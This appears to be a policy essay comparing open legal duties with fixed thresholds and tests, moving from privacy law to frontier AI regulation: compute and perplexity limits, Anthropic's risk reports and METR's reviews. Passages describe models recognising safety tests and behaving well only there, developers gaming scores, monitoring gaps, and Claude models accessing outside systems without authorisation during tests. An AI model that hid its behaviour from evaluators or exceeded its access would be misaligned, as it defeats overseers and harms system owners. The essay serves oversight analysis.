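Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offered companies more certainty. It gives a company a defence against negligence claims over a data breach if the company had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The company has to prove that it qualifies. If NIST revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version, which avoids the sudden changes that mortgage lenders faced when Fannie Mae altered its software.

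Utah passed a similar law in 2021, but it denies the defence to a company that knew of a specific threat and failed to respond within a reasonable time. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

There is no good evidence that breaches fell as a result, and such evidence would be hard to find because reported breaches depend on how many companies notice and disclose them. A company with customers in every state can also face lawsuits where no such defence exists, so one state's law may hardly affect its decisions. Courts have had few chances to interpret the defence, which leaves companies unsure how much it protects them. NIST's framework sets broad goals and has no pass mark, so two experts could disagree about whether a company "reasonably conforms" to it, much as they would about whether the company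 was careful.

### The missing "reject" button

European law on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, shows how companies respond to an open duty. A site generally needs consent before it sets advertising cookies, and the GDPR requires that consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Many sites respond by buying a ready-made consent banner from a specialist vendor.

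*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners from the five most popular vendors on 680 of the 10,000 most visited sites in the UK. It checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and almost a third treated scrolling, merely visiting or similar behaviour as consent.

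Vague wording can't explain all of this. The GDPR's preamble specifically rules out pre-ticked boxes, and 56% of the sites used them anyway.

Nouwens and colleagues also tested whether banner design affected consent, using a browser extension that showed different banners to 40 people in the United States. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly students and graduates, so the exact figure may not apply to everyone, but the increase shows why a site that earns money from advertising would hide the button.

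Cookie banners have since improved. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering a way to reject cookies rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024. These figures are approximate because the archives failed to reproduce many banners and the detection software missed some that offered no way to refuse.

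More sites complied in countries whose regulators had published specific guidance (a correlation of 0.62) or brought more cases (0.42). These correlations don't show what caused the improvement, and one of the researchers works for the French regulator, CNIL. But in France, Dimova and colleagues saw "Reject" buttons spread quickly in 2022, after CNIL had penalised Google and Meta for making refusal harder than acceptance. They saw no comparable jump after CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in 2021. This timing suggests that clear guidance worked much better once companies had seen others penalised for ignoring it.

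In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad checked 2,061 sites from the UK for *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026). About half showed a cookie notice, and at least half of those notices broke British rules. A third of the notices offered no direct way to refuse, and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting.

Even a prominent "reject" button may not prevent tracking. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite an earlier study of 97,000 European sites, in which 65% of those with a "reject" option still set advertising or analytics cookies after a visitor chose it. A regulator who checked only the banners would have passed many of these sites.

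### Seals and paperwork

Private certification has produced similar results. In a 2011 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, judged by a security company's tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site that people already trust, and TRUSTe did little to keep dubious sites out. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, were somewhat safer than average.

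TRUSTe's customers paid for its seals, just as Gujarat's factories had paid their auditors. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

The law professor Ari Ezra Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that paperwork can replace protection under open duties too. The argument builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's finding that American courts had come to treat employers' anti-discrimination policies as evidence that the employers didn't discriminate. In privacy, compliance staff and software vendors turn a company's duty to be "reasonable" into policies, training records and assessment forms. Regulators and courts then accept these documents as evidence of compliance, so companies in effect decide what the law requires of them.

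Facebook's experience supports Waldman's argument. A settlement with the FTC required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside firm assess it every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that the programme was working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users without their permission. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

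Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2011, after interviewing nine corporate privacy officers in the United States. The officers said that the vagueness of the FTC's standard and the embarrassment of disclosing breaches had pushed their companies beyond bare compliance. But these officers had been recommended as leaders by others in the industry, and they were describing their own work. Waldman later interviewed engineers and designers, many of whom said that privacy rarely came up when they built products.

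### Why open duties turn into checklists

A company can't act on the word "reasonable" until someone turns it into tasks. Its lawyers will usually look at what regulators have recommended and what competitors do, because a court is likely to look there too. They turn this into a checklist, and following it is cheaper and legally safer than finding out what would protect people best. An open standard therefore often produces detailed rules, but vendors and lawyers write them in private, and nobody has to show that they work.

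Enforcement can reinforce the habit. An official who supervises hundreds of companies can confirm in minutes that a policy or a button exists, but finding out what happens to the data takes much longer, and customers can't easily see it either. If the company also profits from the practice that the law is meant to restrain, it has a strong incentive to improve what people inspect and leave the rest unchanged.

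An open standard could still do better than a fixed list if officials checked results. Checking is fairly easy for cookies, since software can click "reject" on thousands of websites and count the cookies that appear anyway. Regulators have no equally simple way to find out whether a frontier developer's safety framework is preventing a catastrophe.

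## Can a fixed threshold or test show that a frontier model is safe?

A regulator that can't tell whether a safety framework works may prefer a rule based on something it can measure. A bright-line rule for AI might set a deadline for an action, a limit on the computation used to develop a model, or a minimum test score for the model.

Deadlines are the simplest rules to apply. An official can check whether a developer reported an incident within SB 53's 15-day limit, or within the 24-hour limit that National Law Review describes for the most urgent cases, without judging how dangerous the model is. But a limit on computation or a pass mark on a test is useful only if the number is related to the danger.

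### How a compute threshold works

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The developer must then assess and reduce severe risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that its model is an exception. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

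For the main training run of a language model, engineers commonly use the estimate

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.*

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold.

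Someone who knows what hardware the developer used can check that figure. For example, 30,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 120 days, would do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from the formula because the model writes many practice answers, and the number varies by task.

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. Each year the California Department of Technology must consider whether SB 53's definitions need updating. According to its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must aim for a simple test that lets developers tell before training whether the law will cover them and lets outsiders verify the answer. Compute does fairly well on all three counts. A capability test can't be used before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. LawAI's *Draft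 Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from a legal research institute, adds that thresholds help keep a law narrow and in proportion to the problem, but warns that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete.

Crossing the compute threshold in California also has fairly mild consequences. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a developer that reaches the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish a high-level transparency report instead of a safety framework. A harmless model above the compute threshold therefore means some paperwork for its developer. A compute threshold can still be useful as a first filter if it produces many false alarms of that kind, but not if it misses many dangerous models.

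### Frontier models below the line

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world were assuming that larger training runs were the way to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. One of these is to let a model do more computation when someone uses it. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 1% of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. With 300 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

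*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.*

The model's training compute is the same whether its user pays for one attempt or 300.

Better algorithms also weaken the link between computation and ability. If they halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would be matched in 2027 by one that took 5 × 10²⁵, which would not count as a frontier model in California.

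This seems to have happened already. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

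Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53, because the law covers any company that has ever trained or started to train a model above the threshold. But according to National Law Review, the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would apparently fall outside that duty, however capable it was, even though it would be well above the EU's threshold.

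backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a company with a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be able to train a dangerous model. The same reasoning applies to domestic law. A legislature can lower its threshold, but it then covers more companies, and better algorithms will eventually bring capable models under the new line too. Google, which would use 10²⁶ only as a placeholder, has good reason to want a test of capability in its place.

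California may also come to rely less on the threshold. In November its government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If it did so, the state would have to decide which test results were good enough.

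### How much does a passed test prove?

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is safe to release. A safe model passes the required test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 665 of the 700 safe ones would pass, and so would 60 of the 300 unsafe ones. The chance that a model is safe, given that it passed, is

*665 ÷ (665 + 60) ≈ 92%.*

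Now suppose the law makes the test public in advance, developers train their models to do well on it, and unsafe models then pass 80% of the time. The table compares the two situations.

| | Unsafe models rarely pass | Unsafe models usually pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, out of 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Unsafe models that pass, out of 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Chance that a model is safe if it passes | 92% | 73% |
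| Chance that a model is safe if it fails | 13% | 37% |

In the second case, a pass raises the regulator's confidence that the model is safe by only about three percentage points, while a failure lowers it from 70% to 37%. A well-known test can therefore justify stopping a release even when passing it is little reason to allow one.

Training towards a test can also make models safer. Developers might respond to a test for help with biological weapons by removing the dangerous knowledge from their models. If that raised the share of safe models from 70% to 90%, a pass would leave the regulator about 91% confident that a model was safe, even if unsafe models still passed 80% of the time. The test result would add only about one percentage point to the regulator's confidence. The rest would depend on knowing that developers had fixed the problem, so the regulator would need to look at how they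 had trained their models.

Even 92% confidence may not be enough if an unsafe model could cause a catastrophe, because about one in twelve of the models that passed would be unsafe. To reach 99% confidence from the same starting point, the regulator would need a test that unsafe models passed only about 2% of the time.

A second test helps if the two can fail for different reasons. If the two tests were independent and each as good as the original one, a model that passed both would have a 98% chance of being safe. But if the unsafe models that passed one test would pass the other for the same reason, the regulator would learn almost nothing new from the second pass.

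The share of unsafe models that pass a test is the most important number here and the hardest to find. Researchers can estimate it by training models with hidden flaws and measuring how often the test catches them, but those flaws might be easier to detect than unintended ones. A law that requires only a passing score sets no limit on this share, which can rise without any change in the law or the test.

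Keeping a test's questions secret would make it harder for developers to train a model specifically to answer them. It would also make a bright-line rule less attractive to developers, because they could no longer be sure before the official test that their model would pass.

### Models that recognise a test

An unsafe model can pass a safety test even if its developer didn't train it to pass. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated, according to excerpts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published that month.

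A model that recognises a safety test doesn't necessarily behave worse when it thinks nobody is watching. But because both a safe model and an unsafe one hiding its usual behaviour could do well in a test they recognise, a good result there is weaker evidence of safety than good behaviour in what the model takes to be ordinary work. A model may also learn to recognise safety tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, which engineers wrote to detect tests.

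More realistic tests and checks on models in everyday use could help. But a regulator can't safely wait for a real attack to find out whether a model would assist it, and the model might behave differently in a simulated attack, even a realistic one.

A score based on single tries can also be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. Imagine a safeguard that blocks 97% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, someone who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

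*1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.*

A pass mark of 97% on single tries would give little assurance against an attacker who keeps trying. A regulator would do better to require testers to make many attempts, rewording the request each time, and to report how many it took before one succeeded.

### OpenAI proposes a limit on perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of line. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

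Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.*

If the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next, its perplexity on them is 4, the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity rises and falls with loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Pachocki wants to measure them after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning.

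A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made perplexity part of a broader plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a figure for that limit, say who would check compliance or name a penalty.

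Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent evaluator judges the safeguards, because a developer that couldn't satisfy the evaluator would have to stop. If each developer judges its own safeguards, Downes is close to right. The plan would combine a bright-line rule about when to stop with an open standard about when to continue, and OpenAI has so far said much more about the rule.

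A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it would catch more efficient pretraining, which lowers a model's perplexity without raising its compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural measure for setting limits. Perplexity has also outlasted many benchmarks that are now too easy for models, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

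### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's loss figures and welcomed OpenAI's. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which are older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

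OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz observes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly past GPT-4, they could still have built GPT-5.2. The limit would matter more today, since OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2.

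Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. He compared open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, that had the same perplexity before reinforcement learning. Their scores on an index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. The 52% figure might well be too low for them, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else.

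Kaplan also sees a danger in that shift. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely than pretraining to give a model aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore push developers towards the riskier method. Lorica notes that developers might also use the time to find better ways to train their next models.

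### How a developer could fake a worse score

Kaplan's remaining objection is that perplexity is easy to game. Developers usually want a model to look as capable as possible, but under this limit they would want it to look worse at predicting text than it is. Kaplan argues that they could, at almost no cost, change the training to raise perplexity without weakening the model.

Part of the problem is that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms in the formula add up to −300 for both. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 3 and a perplexity of about 20, while one that splits it into 150 shorter tokens has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7. Mowshowitz lists this, along with differences in data and training methods, as a reason scores from different developers are hard to compare.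 A regulator could solve this part of the problem by choosing the text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Other tricks would be harder to rule out. A developer might hold back some useful text and train the model on it after the official measurement. It could also make the model spread its predictions a little more evenly across the possible tokens, which raises the loss but leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. An inspector who could examine the model and its training records might notice either trick, but that would involve much more than reading a number. Measurements can also mislead when the developer is honest. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested its models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artifact of how it took the measurements.

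Pachocki would have developers set limits using perplexity together with other measurements, so his proposal is stronger than some of these criticisms suggest. Perplexity could be quite useful as one of several warning signs, because developers could see a sharp fall early and would then have good reason to examine the model more closely before training it further. But a steady perplexity would be no reason to be less careful, given what happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. No one knows which dangerous abilities will appear at which perplexity, so any particular limit would be partly a guess.

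Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability once its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but developers could still game them. If a high capability score delays a developer's next project, the developer has a reason to test the model badly. It would struggle to hide the abilities of a product that millions of customers use, but it could more easily understate those of a model used only inside the company.

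These measures would mainly show how much damage a model could do, and a regulator also needs to know whether the safeguards would prevent it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses part of that question by reporting how well the company oversees its AI agents. It also reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. California's officials want the power to cap AI systems that design their own successors, and the share of research done by AI would be an obvious basis for such a cap. But someone would have to decide whether a model that wrote the code for an engineer's idea had done half of the work or nearly all of it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures from inside the company, where they could see how it had made such decisions.

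## Do open duties to assess risk produce better evidence?

A law can also require the developer itself to look for severe risks and explain in writing how large they are. The developer usually writes a safety framework and then risk reports. The framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what safeguards it will add. In the risk reports, the developer applies the framework to particular models. The most demanding form of written assessment is a safety case, which offshore oil operators already have to write.

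Suppose a developer's framework commits it to tighter security once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. In its risk report, the developer has to explain whether the new model can do this, how the developer knows, and why the security is good enough. A test score might be part of the answer, but the developer also has to justify relying on the test.

### What must developers write, and who can reject it?

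California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing, model security and the risks of using the model inside the company. In its report on each new frontier model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act requires much the same but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit.

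Under the EU's code of practice, a developer gives its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. In the report, the developer must justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Law | Who sees the documents? | Who can reject them? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public, except for the internal-use summaries | Nobody, but the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework |
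| New York, RAISE Act | The public and a new state office | Nobody before release |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The public, and an auditor who checks whether the developer followed its framework | Nobody before release |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | The Commission, which can demand more safeguards or have a model withdrawn |

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for approval, as an offshore operator must. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* nevertheless finds that three states' laws have together moved American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. The reports that developers wrote voluntarily are therefore a fair guide to what these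 laws will produce.

### How Anthropic argues that its risk is low

Anthropic has gone further than the state laws require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded in October 2025 that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. By August 2026, the company's report on the previous six months ran to 186 pages. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

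Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm covertly. Several others concern the models' aims. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it were wrong about those aims, though it is less confident that they would if the misalignment were pervasive.

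Anthropic bases its judgement that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, its review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates each of these as enough to support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how the four combine.

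In a hypothetical example, a reader starts with a 20% chance that the model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if the model is aligned. Four independent pieces would cut the chance to about 1.5%. But if a misaligned model could produce all four by recognising tests and behaving well in them, they would count as little more than one piece, and the chance would still be about 11%. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

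A report of this kind can also contain facts that no legislator would have thought to ask for. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights Anthropic's disclosures of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and of direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic also revealed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests, and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk because of it. A fixed test would have revealed these facts only if someone had already known to look for them.

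### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The three reviewers, who all work at METR, called their review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, not the wider access Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators.

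Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator learns little from a rating of "low" if Anthropic would probably have given the same rating had the risk been moderate.

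Their reason for agreeing may not hold for long, because a model that is too weak to do great harm this year may have a much stronger successor next year. Good safeguards, by contrast, might still work on the successor. Anthropic itself warns that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. A regulator who read only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss how much that agreement depends on the model being weak, and developers are spending billions of dollars to make models stronger.

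METR had reached similar verdicts before. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's pilot report that the risk of sabotage was low, after obtaining further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak and relied partly on weeks of public use without an incident.

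In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

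That kind of evidence helps in judging a model already in use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. It also depends on someone noticing when things go wrong. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it was assessing that model's risks in February.

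The discovery of the fourth incident is one of the better arguments for outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. It found the fourth only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no others as serious. METR's request therefore improved the evidence, even though Anthropic found the incident itself.

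### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. Still, a reader can't know whether an evaluator with such a contract could have published a much harsher review.

The public version of Anthropic's report was a bigger problem because it left out examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But the omission made the company look safer than the full report did, and outsiders learned this only because METR had seen both versions.

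Something similar happened with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was accelerating its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic said the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

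The public wording made a close call sound settled, though it wasn't false. The difference also affects how well Anthropic's warning system works. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged whether its models had reached it.

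METR had much more access for that November work, but Anthropic also made more extensive redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. SB 53 likewise lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what they removed.

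Writing in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders need the evidence itself, and would have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of their data as they can. Readers could then tell whether an evaluator was rigorous or too friendly to the developer. Competitors could copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could help decide what counts as safe.

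Anthropic's worry about speeding up its competitors is a serious objection, particularly for evidence about how to automate research. The objection is much weaker for evidence about failures, such as how often a monitor misses a dangerous action. A government agency could read all the evidence in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the agency's judgement instead of the company's.

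### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, said what abilities would make it pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

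The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies in July 2025. The panel considered what companies did as well as what they wrote, and gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Both exercises measure safety only indirectly, because a company can raise its score by writing a fuller document, and the graders depended largely on what companies chose to disclose.

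A company may promise less once SB 53 makes its framework binding, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accuses Anthropic of doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. That is a reasonable answer from a company whose safety methods change every few months, but Anthropic's legal duty may cover less than its main policy as a result.

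Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group thought OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company hadn't applied. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court could settle what the wording meant, but a company that writes its own rules can easily defend itself by citing their ambiguity.

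### Incidents that nobody has to report

Reports of smaller failures could show whether a framework works, but only if the law counts those failures as incidents.

SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, one from loss of control of the model and the other from tampering with it or stealing it. The third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

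The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems would probably fall outside every category. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and Claude hadn't deceived Anthropic. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway, but on this reading another developer could have legally kept them secret.

The EU's definition has a similar gap. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent that escaped but was caught before it did damage would probably not count. The definition also refers to failures of an AI "system", such as a finished product, while the developers' duty concerns the model inside it. If a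 model gives bad advice through another company's medical app and a patient dies, the two companies may disagree about whether the model "indirectly" caused the death, or the developer may never hear of the death at all.

A more specific trigger for reporting would work better. A law could require a report whenever a model accessed an outside computer without the owner's permission. This rule would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents, however little danger the company saw in them. It would also produce some trivial reports, but a regulator would lose far less by reading those than by missing an early warning.

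### Why a developer might not look

A developer that records a danger and releases the model anyway has written evidence for a future plaintiff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw. Checking would cost $1 million and repairing it $20 million. Left alone, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing $200 million of harm, for which a court would hold an ignorant developer liable 30% of the time and a knowing one 90% of the time. The developer's expected costs are

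*not checking: 10% × 20% × 30% × $200 million = $1.2 million*

*checking, and repairing any flaw: $1 million + 10% × $20 million = $3 million.*

The developer saves money by not checking, although the expected harm to the public is $4 million. Protecting its records from use in court wouldn't change this, because most of the cost of checking comes from the repair. If courts instead treated a failure to check as severely as ignoring a known flaw, not checking would cost $3.6 million and the developer would check. In 2000, the economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico similarly argued that fines for pollution should depend on how hard a company had looked.

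The EPA has tried to reward companies for looking for their own violations. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has waived the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company may still have to pay whatever it saved by breaking the law.

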